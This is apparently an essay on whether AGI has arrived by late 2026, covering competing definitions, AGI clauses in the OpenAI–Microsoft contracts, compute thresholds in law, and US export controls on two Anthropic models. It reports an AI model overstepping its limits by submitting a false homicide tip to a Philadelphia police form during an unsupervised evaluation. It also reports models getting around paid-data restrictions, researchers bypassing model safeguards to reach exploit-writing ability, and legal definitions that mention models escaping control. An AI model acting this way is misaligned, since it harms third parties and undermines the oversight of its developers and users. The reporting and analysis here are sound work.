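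DeepMind's "Competent" level requires a system to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. In spring 2026, Todd concluded that AI had not reached this level. He granted that models were already superhuman at recalling facts and expert at coding tasks several hours long. But he thought almost any human was better at running a project for more than a few days, navigating visually, dealing with people trying to cheat them, and knowing how confident to be.

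Some of that list is out of date. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the best public models complete half of a set of hard tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, though most are software tasks. Todd also wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation. OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through its screen, and takes about 40 minutes per task.

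Some models still often guess when they can't answer a question correctly. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on only 4 percent of such questions, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), so this weakness evidently isn't inherent in language models.

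Whether any current model is a Competent AGI depends mainly on what "most" means. The best models do not qualify if it means nearly all cognitive tasks, but there is a good case that they do if it means just over half, because they do well at writing, research, mathematics and programming, which were deliberately given less weight in the freelance projects. Forrester takes the generous view that AGI has arrived and is barely competent, and criticises sceptics for raising the standard.

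### The case that AGI arrived years ago

Some people think AGI arrived before the September announcements. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made that claim in a 2023 essay, based on generality alone. Agüera y Arcas has since told Musser that he thinks language made the difference. A chess engine and a language model both train on one narrow task, but predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of whatever the text is about. He suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. People can then ask the system for anything they can describe, and it can use other programs for tasks it does poorly.

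People who lose their language after a brain injury may still be able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in humans language is separate from these abilities. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. His claim is about how the models became general, and it could be true of them even though it is false of people.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, went further in a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing that current language models have human-level general intelligence by any reasonable standard. In their view, critics expect machines to be perfect or competent at everything, though no human is either. Einstein, for example, could not speak Mandarin, but nobody concludes that he lacked general intelligence.

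The argument works against critics who cite only a single failure. Walsh told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is probably right, but an eight-year-old also cannot do most of what Astra does. The argument is weaker against critics who care about learning, because Einstein could have learned Mandarin by living in Beijing. A model's gaps matter more if it cannot close them through experience, which has to be tested for each system.

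The interviewer in Stratechery suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning after its developers finish training it. Brockman replied that it makes no difference whether memories are stored in the network or in a file of notes, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He added that writing things down had worked far better than anyone at OpenAI would have predicted two years earlier. Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 supports his claim over the length of a game. There is no comparable evidence yet of a model learning a job over several months the way a new employee does.

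### What the doubters ask for

Goertzel has used Astra and told Musser that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, only faster. He values the speed but thinks the model lacks a creative spark. OpenAI's mathematical results make that criticism harder to accept. For more than a decade, the best result on gaps between primes was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the figure to 240, and Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Finding such a proof looks creative by any ordinary standard, although a system can be inventive in mathematics without being inventive in conversation.

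Marcus would settle the matter with a list. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks and agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Brundage gave odds of ten to one. He will pay $20,000 to a charity if AI falls short by the end of 2027, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if it succeeds. They sorted the tasks by the kind of person who could do them:

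| Human standard | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults (four tasks) | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer searching questions about a new novel; write accurate short biographies and obituaries; master the basics of almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts (two tasks) | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
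| The most proficient humans (four tasks) | Write a Pulitzer-calibre book; write an Oscar-calibre screenplay; make a Nobel-calibre discovery; turn proofs from mathematical papers into a form that a computer can check |

The table assigns the tasks to the three standards in the order they are listed. A system that did everything in the first two rows would have completed only six tasks and would need at least two from the last row to pass, so hardly any human could pass. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, which is correct if one treats the list as a definition. But Marcus and Brundage said only that passing would be strong evidence of generality, not that a system must pass to be general. Failing would therefore be weak evidence about whether a machine is as capable as an ordinary person.

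The bet's other rules are sensible. A panel of judges decides the outcome. An ability counts even if nobody has turned it into a product, as long as someone could do so with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. The rules allow some adaptation to each task, since people also study before they write a screenplay, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

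### Credit for another system's work

That last rule matters more as companies run several advanced models at once. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI presented a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it cannot show that Astra is AGI.

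Readers can easily make the same mistake across companies by combining the results of different models. Astra is outstanding at unfamiliar games, Fable 5.2 at freelance projects and Gemini 4 Argon at not guessing, but no system with all three strengths has taken the tests. A developer could try to build one by sending each task to the best model for it. That system would need its own results, because it might send tasks to the wrong model or lose information between models.

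Astra also wasn't clearly ahead of its rivals when it appeared. The Next Web reported that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, the same as the OpenAI model it replaced and five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general ability should probably say the same of Fable 5.1. The case for singling out Astra rests on its large lead in particular tests, which is different from generality.

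### Eight standards and their results

The table applies each standard to the best evidence for any single system, as of early December 2026.

| Standard | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a system that acts toward goals | Models with a harness complete tasks that users set | Met |
| Generality alone, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig understand it | Models attempt almost any task that people can put into words | Met, arguably since 2023 |
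| Learning any human skill as efficiently as a human (ARC Prize) | Astra beats the human baseline in most levels of unfamiliar games | Met in the games; not shown elsewhere |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Expert results in coding and mathematics; uneven results in design work and judging confidence | Met if "most" means just over half; otherwise not |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025; no 2026 model has an official score | Not shown |
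| Legg's "Minimal AGI" | In November 2026 Legg was still forecasting when it would arrive | Probably not yet |
| OpenAI's charter | Fable 5.2 matches professionals on 41.3% of selected remote projects | Not met |
| The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage | At least two tasks must come from the hardest group | Open until the end of 2027 |

A comparison by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving helps explain why these answers differ so much. Several people are driving from New York to the San Francisco Bay Area. For most of the trip, the name "Bay Area" is precise enough, because everyone agrees that they are heading west and that Nebraska is not the Bay Area. As they get close, one passenger says they have arrived because they have crossed the county line, another is waiting to see the Golden Gate Bridge, and a third has an appointment in San Jose. They disagree about whether they have arrived,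 even though they can all read the same road signs.

In 2015, people who disagreed about the definition of AGI could still agree that no machine had reached it, because every machine fell far short of all their definitions. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3 also left little room for dispute, at least among people who define AGI by learning efficiency. Astra's results a few months later left more. Better evidence can settle how well a model plays a game or designs a ring, but people will keep disagreeing about whether a model is AGI until they say which definition they are using.

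## What happens when a contract or law depends on AGI

Disagreement about the word "AGI" does little harm in conversation. It does much more when a contract or law changes someone's rights once AGI arrives, because somebody then has to decide whether it has arrived.

### The four parts of a legal trigger

A legal trigger has four parts: a condition, the evidence for it, someone who decides whether the evidence is good enough, and a consequence. In a simple case, a crop insurance policy might pay a farmer €50,000 if the nearest official weather station records less than 100 millimetres of rain between April and July. The condition is the low rainfall, the evidence is the station's records, the insurer assesses them, and the consequence is the payment.

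Suppose the policy instead paid out after "a severe drought". The farmer could cite a failed harvest and the insurer a wet June, and both could be sincere. Neither would have known beforehand which records to keep. The decision would depend less on the wording than on who applied it, since a farmer would be more likely than an insurer to see a severe drought. A neutral expert would remove that bias, but experts can also disagree about what "severe" means. Since the policy pays either the full €50,000 or nothing, a small difference in judgement could decide the whole payment.

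Another problem is that the company that builds a system controls much of the evidence about whether it is AGI. A company that would gain from declaring AGI can publicise the tests its model does well on, while one that would lose from declaring it can delay those tests or define the term more strictly.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. For years afterwards, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) collects the public statements about what Microsoft received.

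Huxiu's Chinese commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) describes the clause as a safeguard for the commitment in OpenAI's charter to make AGI benefit everyone. On this reading, Microsoft could profit from everything OpenAI built before AGI, but AGI itself would be too important to belong to one company.

The charter's standard, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", doesn't specify how much work that is or which humans it means. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had met the condition, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by then. The possibility of a false declaration gave OpenAI leverage in negotiations, even if it never made one.

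In December 2024, The Information reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement between the companies contained a more concrete test. As Willison quotes the report, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Huxiu describes the profit test as a second trigger added to the original one, so its exact role is uncertain.

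A profit test makes sense for ensuring that investors get paid before their rights expire, but it is a poor test of general ability. A narrow system that designed profitable drugs could pass, while a system that could do any job might fail because competition kept its prices low. The reported wording is also inexact despite the dollar figure, because it depends on what systems are *able* to earn, which requires a forecast, and the published summary gives no period. A system expected to earn $5 billion a year would pass if the parties counted 20 years of profits but fail if they counted ten.

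In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This addressed Microsoft's fear of a premature declaration. But the announcement described the panel as checking declarations that OpenAI had already made, so the panel could reject a mistaken declaration but had no stated way to act if OpenAI reached AGI without declaring it. The announcement also didn't specify which definition of AGI the panel would use.

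The new agreement also made the consequences smaller. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Verification of AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights, its rights to confidential research methods (which would expire in 2030 anyway) and its share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore still had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. But Microsoft now held about 27 percent of OpenAI, which would offset part of its loss. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying Microsoft, Microsoft's stake would gain roughly 27 cents.

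The same agreement also set a measurable condition. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits based on the amount of calculation used in training. OpenAI said only that the thresholds were much larger than the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had not changed the contract's definition of AGI or the process for determining it. Two months later they removed both from the deal. OpenAI would share revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032. Willison and The Decoder both conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

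| Version | Condition | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original clause | OpenAI achieves AGI | OpenAI | Microsoft loses its commercial rights |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | Not clear from the reports | Microsoft's rights end |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI | An expert panel checks the declaration | Exclusivity, revenue sharing and research rights end |
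| April 2026 | Fixed dates and a payment cap | Nobody needs to | Payments end by 2030; the licence ends in 2032 |

Dates are easy to check and neither side can manipulate them, but they don't depend on what OpenAI builds. If OpenAI created a system in 2028 that could do most of the world's paid work, Microsoft would still have a licence to it, which the original clause was meant to prevent.

The change also reduced the financial risk of using the term "AGI". When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" that September, he added that AGI was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement, according to Huxiu. Declaring an AGI era a year earlier could have started a dispute over billions of dollars.

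### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter contains another trigger based on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The aim is to prevent a race in which nobody has time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but the charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition.

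This trigger has one clear advantage over the Microsoft clause because it depends on a forecast, so it can take effect while there is still time to avoid a race. A promise to stop racing would be useless if it took effect only after someone had built AGI.

But OpenAI's incentive here is the opposite, because declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations to Microsoft, whereas admitting that a rival is close would require it to give up its own position. OpenAI also decides whether the condition is met, and the best evidence about a rival's progress is probably inside the rival's company. OpenAI could avoid the commitment by disputing that the rival is "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" or "close". Microsoft could at least have gone to court over its contract, but the charter is a public statement of principles, and it isn't obvious that any rival could enforce it.

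Shane Legg's forecast shows how hard it would be to hold OpenAI to the promise. He gives Minimal AGI a better-than-even chance, 65 percent, of arriving before 2028, which is well within two years. But OpenAI could fairly reply that Legg's definition is easier to meet than the charter's, that he did not say which company would succeed, and that OpenAI might get there first. If Brockman is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, the condition can never be met, because no rival can come close to building it before OpenAI does.

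### AGI in American defence law

Congress referred to AGI in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the section, which requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials and officers, led by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and plan defences against their use of it.

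The section never defines AGI. It defines only "artificial intelligence", for which it borrows the five alternatives in the 2019 defence act, and "innovation ecosystem". A U.S. Senate bill from July 2025 would have created a similar committee, and it defined AGI as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The word "potential" makes this broader than most definitions, since a system could qualify before it matched human performance on any task.

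Leaving AGI undefined does little harm here. The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and the section expires at the end of 2027. Nobody gains or loses a right if the members disagree about what AGI is, and they can cover several meanings in one report. The same omission would be serious in a law that required companies to stop training a model once it became AGI.

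Section 1535 doesn't mention superintelligence. The word has entered American government in the name of the White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SI Force has given frontier developers, the companies building the most advanced models, until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The deadline applies whether or not any of them has built a superintelligence.

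### General-purpose models in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates broad systems without using the term AGI. As adopted in 2024, it defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many products. It excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. The definition doesn't compare models with people, so a model could qualify even if it were worse than most people at every task.

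"Significant generality" is hard to measure, as Schuett feared. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines with a rough test. A model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines make exceptions for narrow models, such as one that can only transcribe speech, even if their training exceeded that figure.

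Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. For models with "systemic risk", the Act also requires providers to evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. This category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

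Developers can estimate the figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. For each token, the network needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the prediction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which would exceed the European threshold.

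The Commission decides which models belong in the systemic-risk category, subject to the courts. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the argument.

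### State laws and the bills in Congress

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful AI models, covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Counsel Stack, California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broad model that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European one, so the extra European duties would cover the 400-billion-parameter model but SB 53 would not.

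California counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Otherwise, a developer could stop just below the limit, call the result a finished model and continue training it as an "update". The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to exceed the limit. The strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

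The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act in Congress, published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, also set requirements for both generality and computation. A foundation model had to be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks, and a frontier model had to exceed the same threshold of 10^26 operations. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), duties increased with a company's size. The "large" tier required more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI, while the "very large" tier required more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. A start-up that spent $2 billion on a powerful model but had not yet sold anything would have fallen into neither tier.

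That version also defined the harm it was meant to prevent. A "catastrophic risk" was a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident had to involve help with certain weapons, a serious crime or cyberattack committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition is much closer to the law's purpose than a count of operations, but it is harder to apply because someone has to judge what is foreseeable before anything has gone wrong.

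Three proposals were before Congress in early December 2026, none of them yet law. Hashim and colleagues find that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who provides the evidence and what follows from it:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
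| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and developers are liable for some unintended actions |

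The SAFE AI Act, announced in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would also let a federal testing centre require companies to limit how fast their models gain capabilities and to keep the models' development under human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the centre to ban fully automated AI research. The provision comes close to Schuett's suggestion of regulating a system's ability to improve itself instead of regulating AGI. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

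### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The US government had already taken two advanced models off the market without any of these bills. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

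According to the law firm, the letter followed reports that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports, from a copy seen by Reuters, that the letter's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Nobody had to decide whether either model was AGI or how much computation had gone into training it.

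The letter cited two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Officials often use such "is informed" letters to stop chip sales to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). They don't publish the letters, and that secrecy suits a warning about one suspicious buyer better than a rule affecting every user of a product.

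The legal basis was weak. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns specific countries, and the firm knows of no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person. The department had also said in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting someone use software remotely was not an export unless the underlying technology or source code was transferred. A bill then pending in Congress to let the department regulate remote access would have been unnecessary if it already had that power. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the department could not easily have relied on its list of controlled items, because it had rescinded the rule that would have added model weights, the numbers that make up a trained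 network.

Six days after the letter, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Commerce to explain it. They asked which laws the department had relied on, what tests supported its finding, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who could restore access and by what criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). These questions cover all four parts of a trigger, and people outside the department could answer hardly any of them from public information. The members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency process for identifying emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

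Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restrictions on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models a few days later. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and addressing them. An Anthropic customer had meanwhile sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's powers.

The case suggests that governments can act on advanced AI without first agreeing on a definition of AGI. Commerce acted within days of the models' release because it focused on a specific ability and a specific danger. But other developers could not tell which abilities would lead to the same treatment, and Anthropic had no published standard to meet. Lawfare points out that it was also unclear whether the controls applied to the model's weights, to dangerous outputs or to access in general. The Center for American Progress argues that the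 episode effectively turned voluntary government review into licensing.

### What measurable substitutes miss

A compute threshold avoids most of this uncertainty. A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross the threshold, and an inspector can check the records afterwards. The threshold also exempts most universities and small companies, which can't afford such large training runs. A company that disliked the result would have to falsify a number, which is much riskier than interpreting "AGI" in its own favor.

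Computation only indicates what a model might be able to do, and that relationship changes over time. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations this year, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds every year. The same ability would take about 7 × 10^25 operations next year, which is below California's threshold, and about 7 × 10^24 after three years, which is below the EU's. Only the oldest model would be covered by both laws, even though all three would be equally dangerous.

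Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. The preamble to the EU's Act says that computation used to generate training data should count toward the total. California's definition counts computation used to modify an earlier model but doesn't expressly count computation used by a separate model to generate training data. Neither threshold takes account of the harness, although a better harness greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's play in unfamiliar games without extra training.

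A fixed compute threshold can come to cover too many models as well as too few. As chips get cheaper, companies will use more than 10^25 operations to train models that are well behind the leaders, and regulators will have to spend time on products that pose no unusual risk. The European Commission can amend its threshold in response, while in California a state department must recommend changes every year from 2027, which the legislature can adopt or ignore.

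Another solution is to compare models with one another. The Center for American Progress quotes a description from the process that followed a June 2026 executive order, which defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means the day someone applies the description, it never goes out of date. But a model could then leave the category because a competitor released a better one, even though the first model was no less able than before to help someone attack a power grid. If "today" means the day officials wrote the description, it will go out of date, as any fixed number would.

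Tests of specific abilities measure more directly what lawmakers care about, but they can't be run until a model exists, and the results depend on the testers' skill and the harness they use. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to use computation to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide what the developers must do. The European rules partly work this way, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. In the June case, officials could have used a compute threshold to identify Fable 5 as a model that deserved close examination before its release, but not to judge whether the flaw in its safeguards was serious enough to take the model away from its users.

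## Why deployment may matter more than the label

A contract or law that depends on AGI is based on the assumption that something important changes once a system reaches a certain level of ability. Many researchers think this is the wrong moment to watch for, because the same system can do great harm or almost none depending on where it is used.

Some argue that deployment matters more than the label because a system's effects on people depend on what it can do, which machines and people it can reach, how many people use it, how often it makes mistakes, and who checks its work. Calling a system AGI settles none of these. It doesn't fully specify even the system's abilities, since a system that meets one definition of AGI may lack abilities that another requires. They conclude that anyone who wants to predict or limit the effects should examine these facts directly instead of arguing about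 the name.

### One model in two settings

Suppose a language model makes a serious mistake in one of every 1,000 tasks. An insurance company has it draft 1,000 letters, and an employee who catches nine out of ten mistakes reads each letter before it goes out. An online shop lets the same model issue refunds, close accounts and change addresses ten million times a year, and nobody checks its work.

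| | Letters | Account changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Expected mistakes | 1 | 10,000 |
| Share that nobody catches | 10% | 100% |
| **Expected mistakes that reach customers** | **0.1** | **10,000** |

The shop's customers suffer 100,000 times as many mistakes as the insurer's, although both companies use the same model. If the shop switched to a model that was a hundred times more reliable, about 100 mistakes would still reach its customers, a thousand times as many as reach the insurer's customers with the less reliable model. The calculation also leaves out how bad each mistake is. A customer can query a badly worded letter, but someone whose account disappears may lose money before anyone notices.

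### A false tip from a small model

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model that hardly anyone would call AGI. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and wrote that it might have information, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip as mentioning "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

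Filling in a web form takes very little intelligence. The model could do harm because it had access to the live internet, no person approved its actions, and Anthropic's instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The instructions did forbid logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable". They later found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and it had never reached investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of unintended behaviour, including getting around restrictions on data that required a fee, and reports that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". One harmless tip is weak evidence of how often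 such things happen, but it shows that a model can interfere with a murder investigation without remarkable abilities.

Anthropic addressed both the deployment and the model. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour, and it began changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

### Familiar attacks with cheap models

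AI short of AGI has also let criminals do more harm. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned on 24 November of a marked rise since September in attacks using software that lets AI agents search for and exploit security flaws. Security professionals built this kind of software to test their own defences. Attackers were combining it with "cheap, capable open models", which anyone can download, or with access to other companies' models bought from illegal resellers.

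The NCSC found that these attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. But the tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In minutes, an agent can find a forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thought ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

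This supports the deployment argument, since the rise came from wide access to good-enough models and not from a breakthrough in the best ones. But the agency's word "capable" also matters, because a model too weak to operate the tools would have been useless to the attackers. A week later, the NCSC issued another warning, this time about ability. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw. The agency called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

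### The case that AGI is not a milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader version of the deployment argument in spring 2025, after OpenAI released its o3 model and some commentators called it AGI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

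Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that the scientists had succeeded, and the weapon changed world politics at once. They expect neither to be true of AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could tell when AGI had arrived, because they find a serious flaw in each of three common kinds of definition. Some definitions depend on a system's inner workings, which are hard to observe. Others depend on test results, which encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful. The rest depend on effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the definition in OpenAI's charter in this group. They think that definition would be useful if anyone could apply it in advance, but argue that it describes the world and not the system. For example, whether AI can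 outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Society shouldn't and won't allow that, so the system could not do the whole job however capable it was.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to be slow because people and organisations need time to adopt a technology and adjust to it, a process called diffusion. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Companies have to develop useful products, train their staff and reorganise their work, while governments settle the rules. They point out that even during the Industrial Revolution, average growth stayed below 3 percent a year, and that the period was remarkable because growth continued for decades. At 2.5 percent a year, an economy grows by 28 percent in ten years and more than triples in fifty.

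Testing is one source of delay. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Narayanan's view that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from failures in real conditions. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers may not want to be exposed to the failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to catastrophic risk. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks, and power as the ability to change the environment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, which is a capability. He has also described it as ordering materials and giving directions to people, which it can do only if someone grants it power. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep even a very capable system under supervision. They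 expect companies to have strong business reasons to do so, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

The essay also cites work by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who argue that AI researchers should stop treating AGI as their field's "North star". Their claim is about what researchers should aim for, so someone could accept it and still think that AGI would change the world overnight. One reason to agree is that a single grand goal can make useful work look like a distraction. For example, a program that reads X-rays reliably might save many lives without bringing AGI any closer.

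The argument that AI will diffuse slowly is strongest for ordinary businesses. A hospital or bank that makes a mistake can lose customers, face a lawsuit or break the law, so it has good reason to move carefully. Criminals have fewer reasons to wait. They don't need a regulator's approval, and an attack that fails 99 times out of 100 may still pay if each attempt costs almost nothing. The rise the NCSC reported took about three months. Slow diffusion may therefore delay many of AI's benefits longer than some of its harms.

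History may also be a poor guide to how quickly later improvements in AI spread. A factory that switched from steam to electricity had to rearrange its machines, but a company that already uses a language model can often switch to a better one without reorganising again. New abilities can therefore reach its customers much faster than the first ones did.

### Why capability still matters

Capability can matter even if the label doesn't. Meteorologists call a tropical storm in the Atlantic a hurricane once its sustained winds reach 119 kilometres an hour. A storm just below that speed is about as dangerous as one just above it, so a homeowner has every reason to care how strong the wind is but little reason to care which side of the line the storm falls on.

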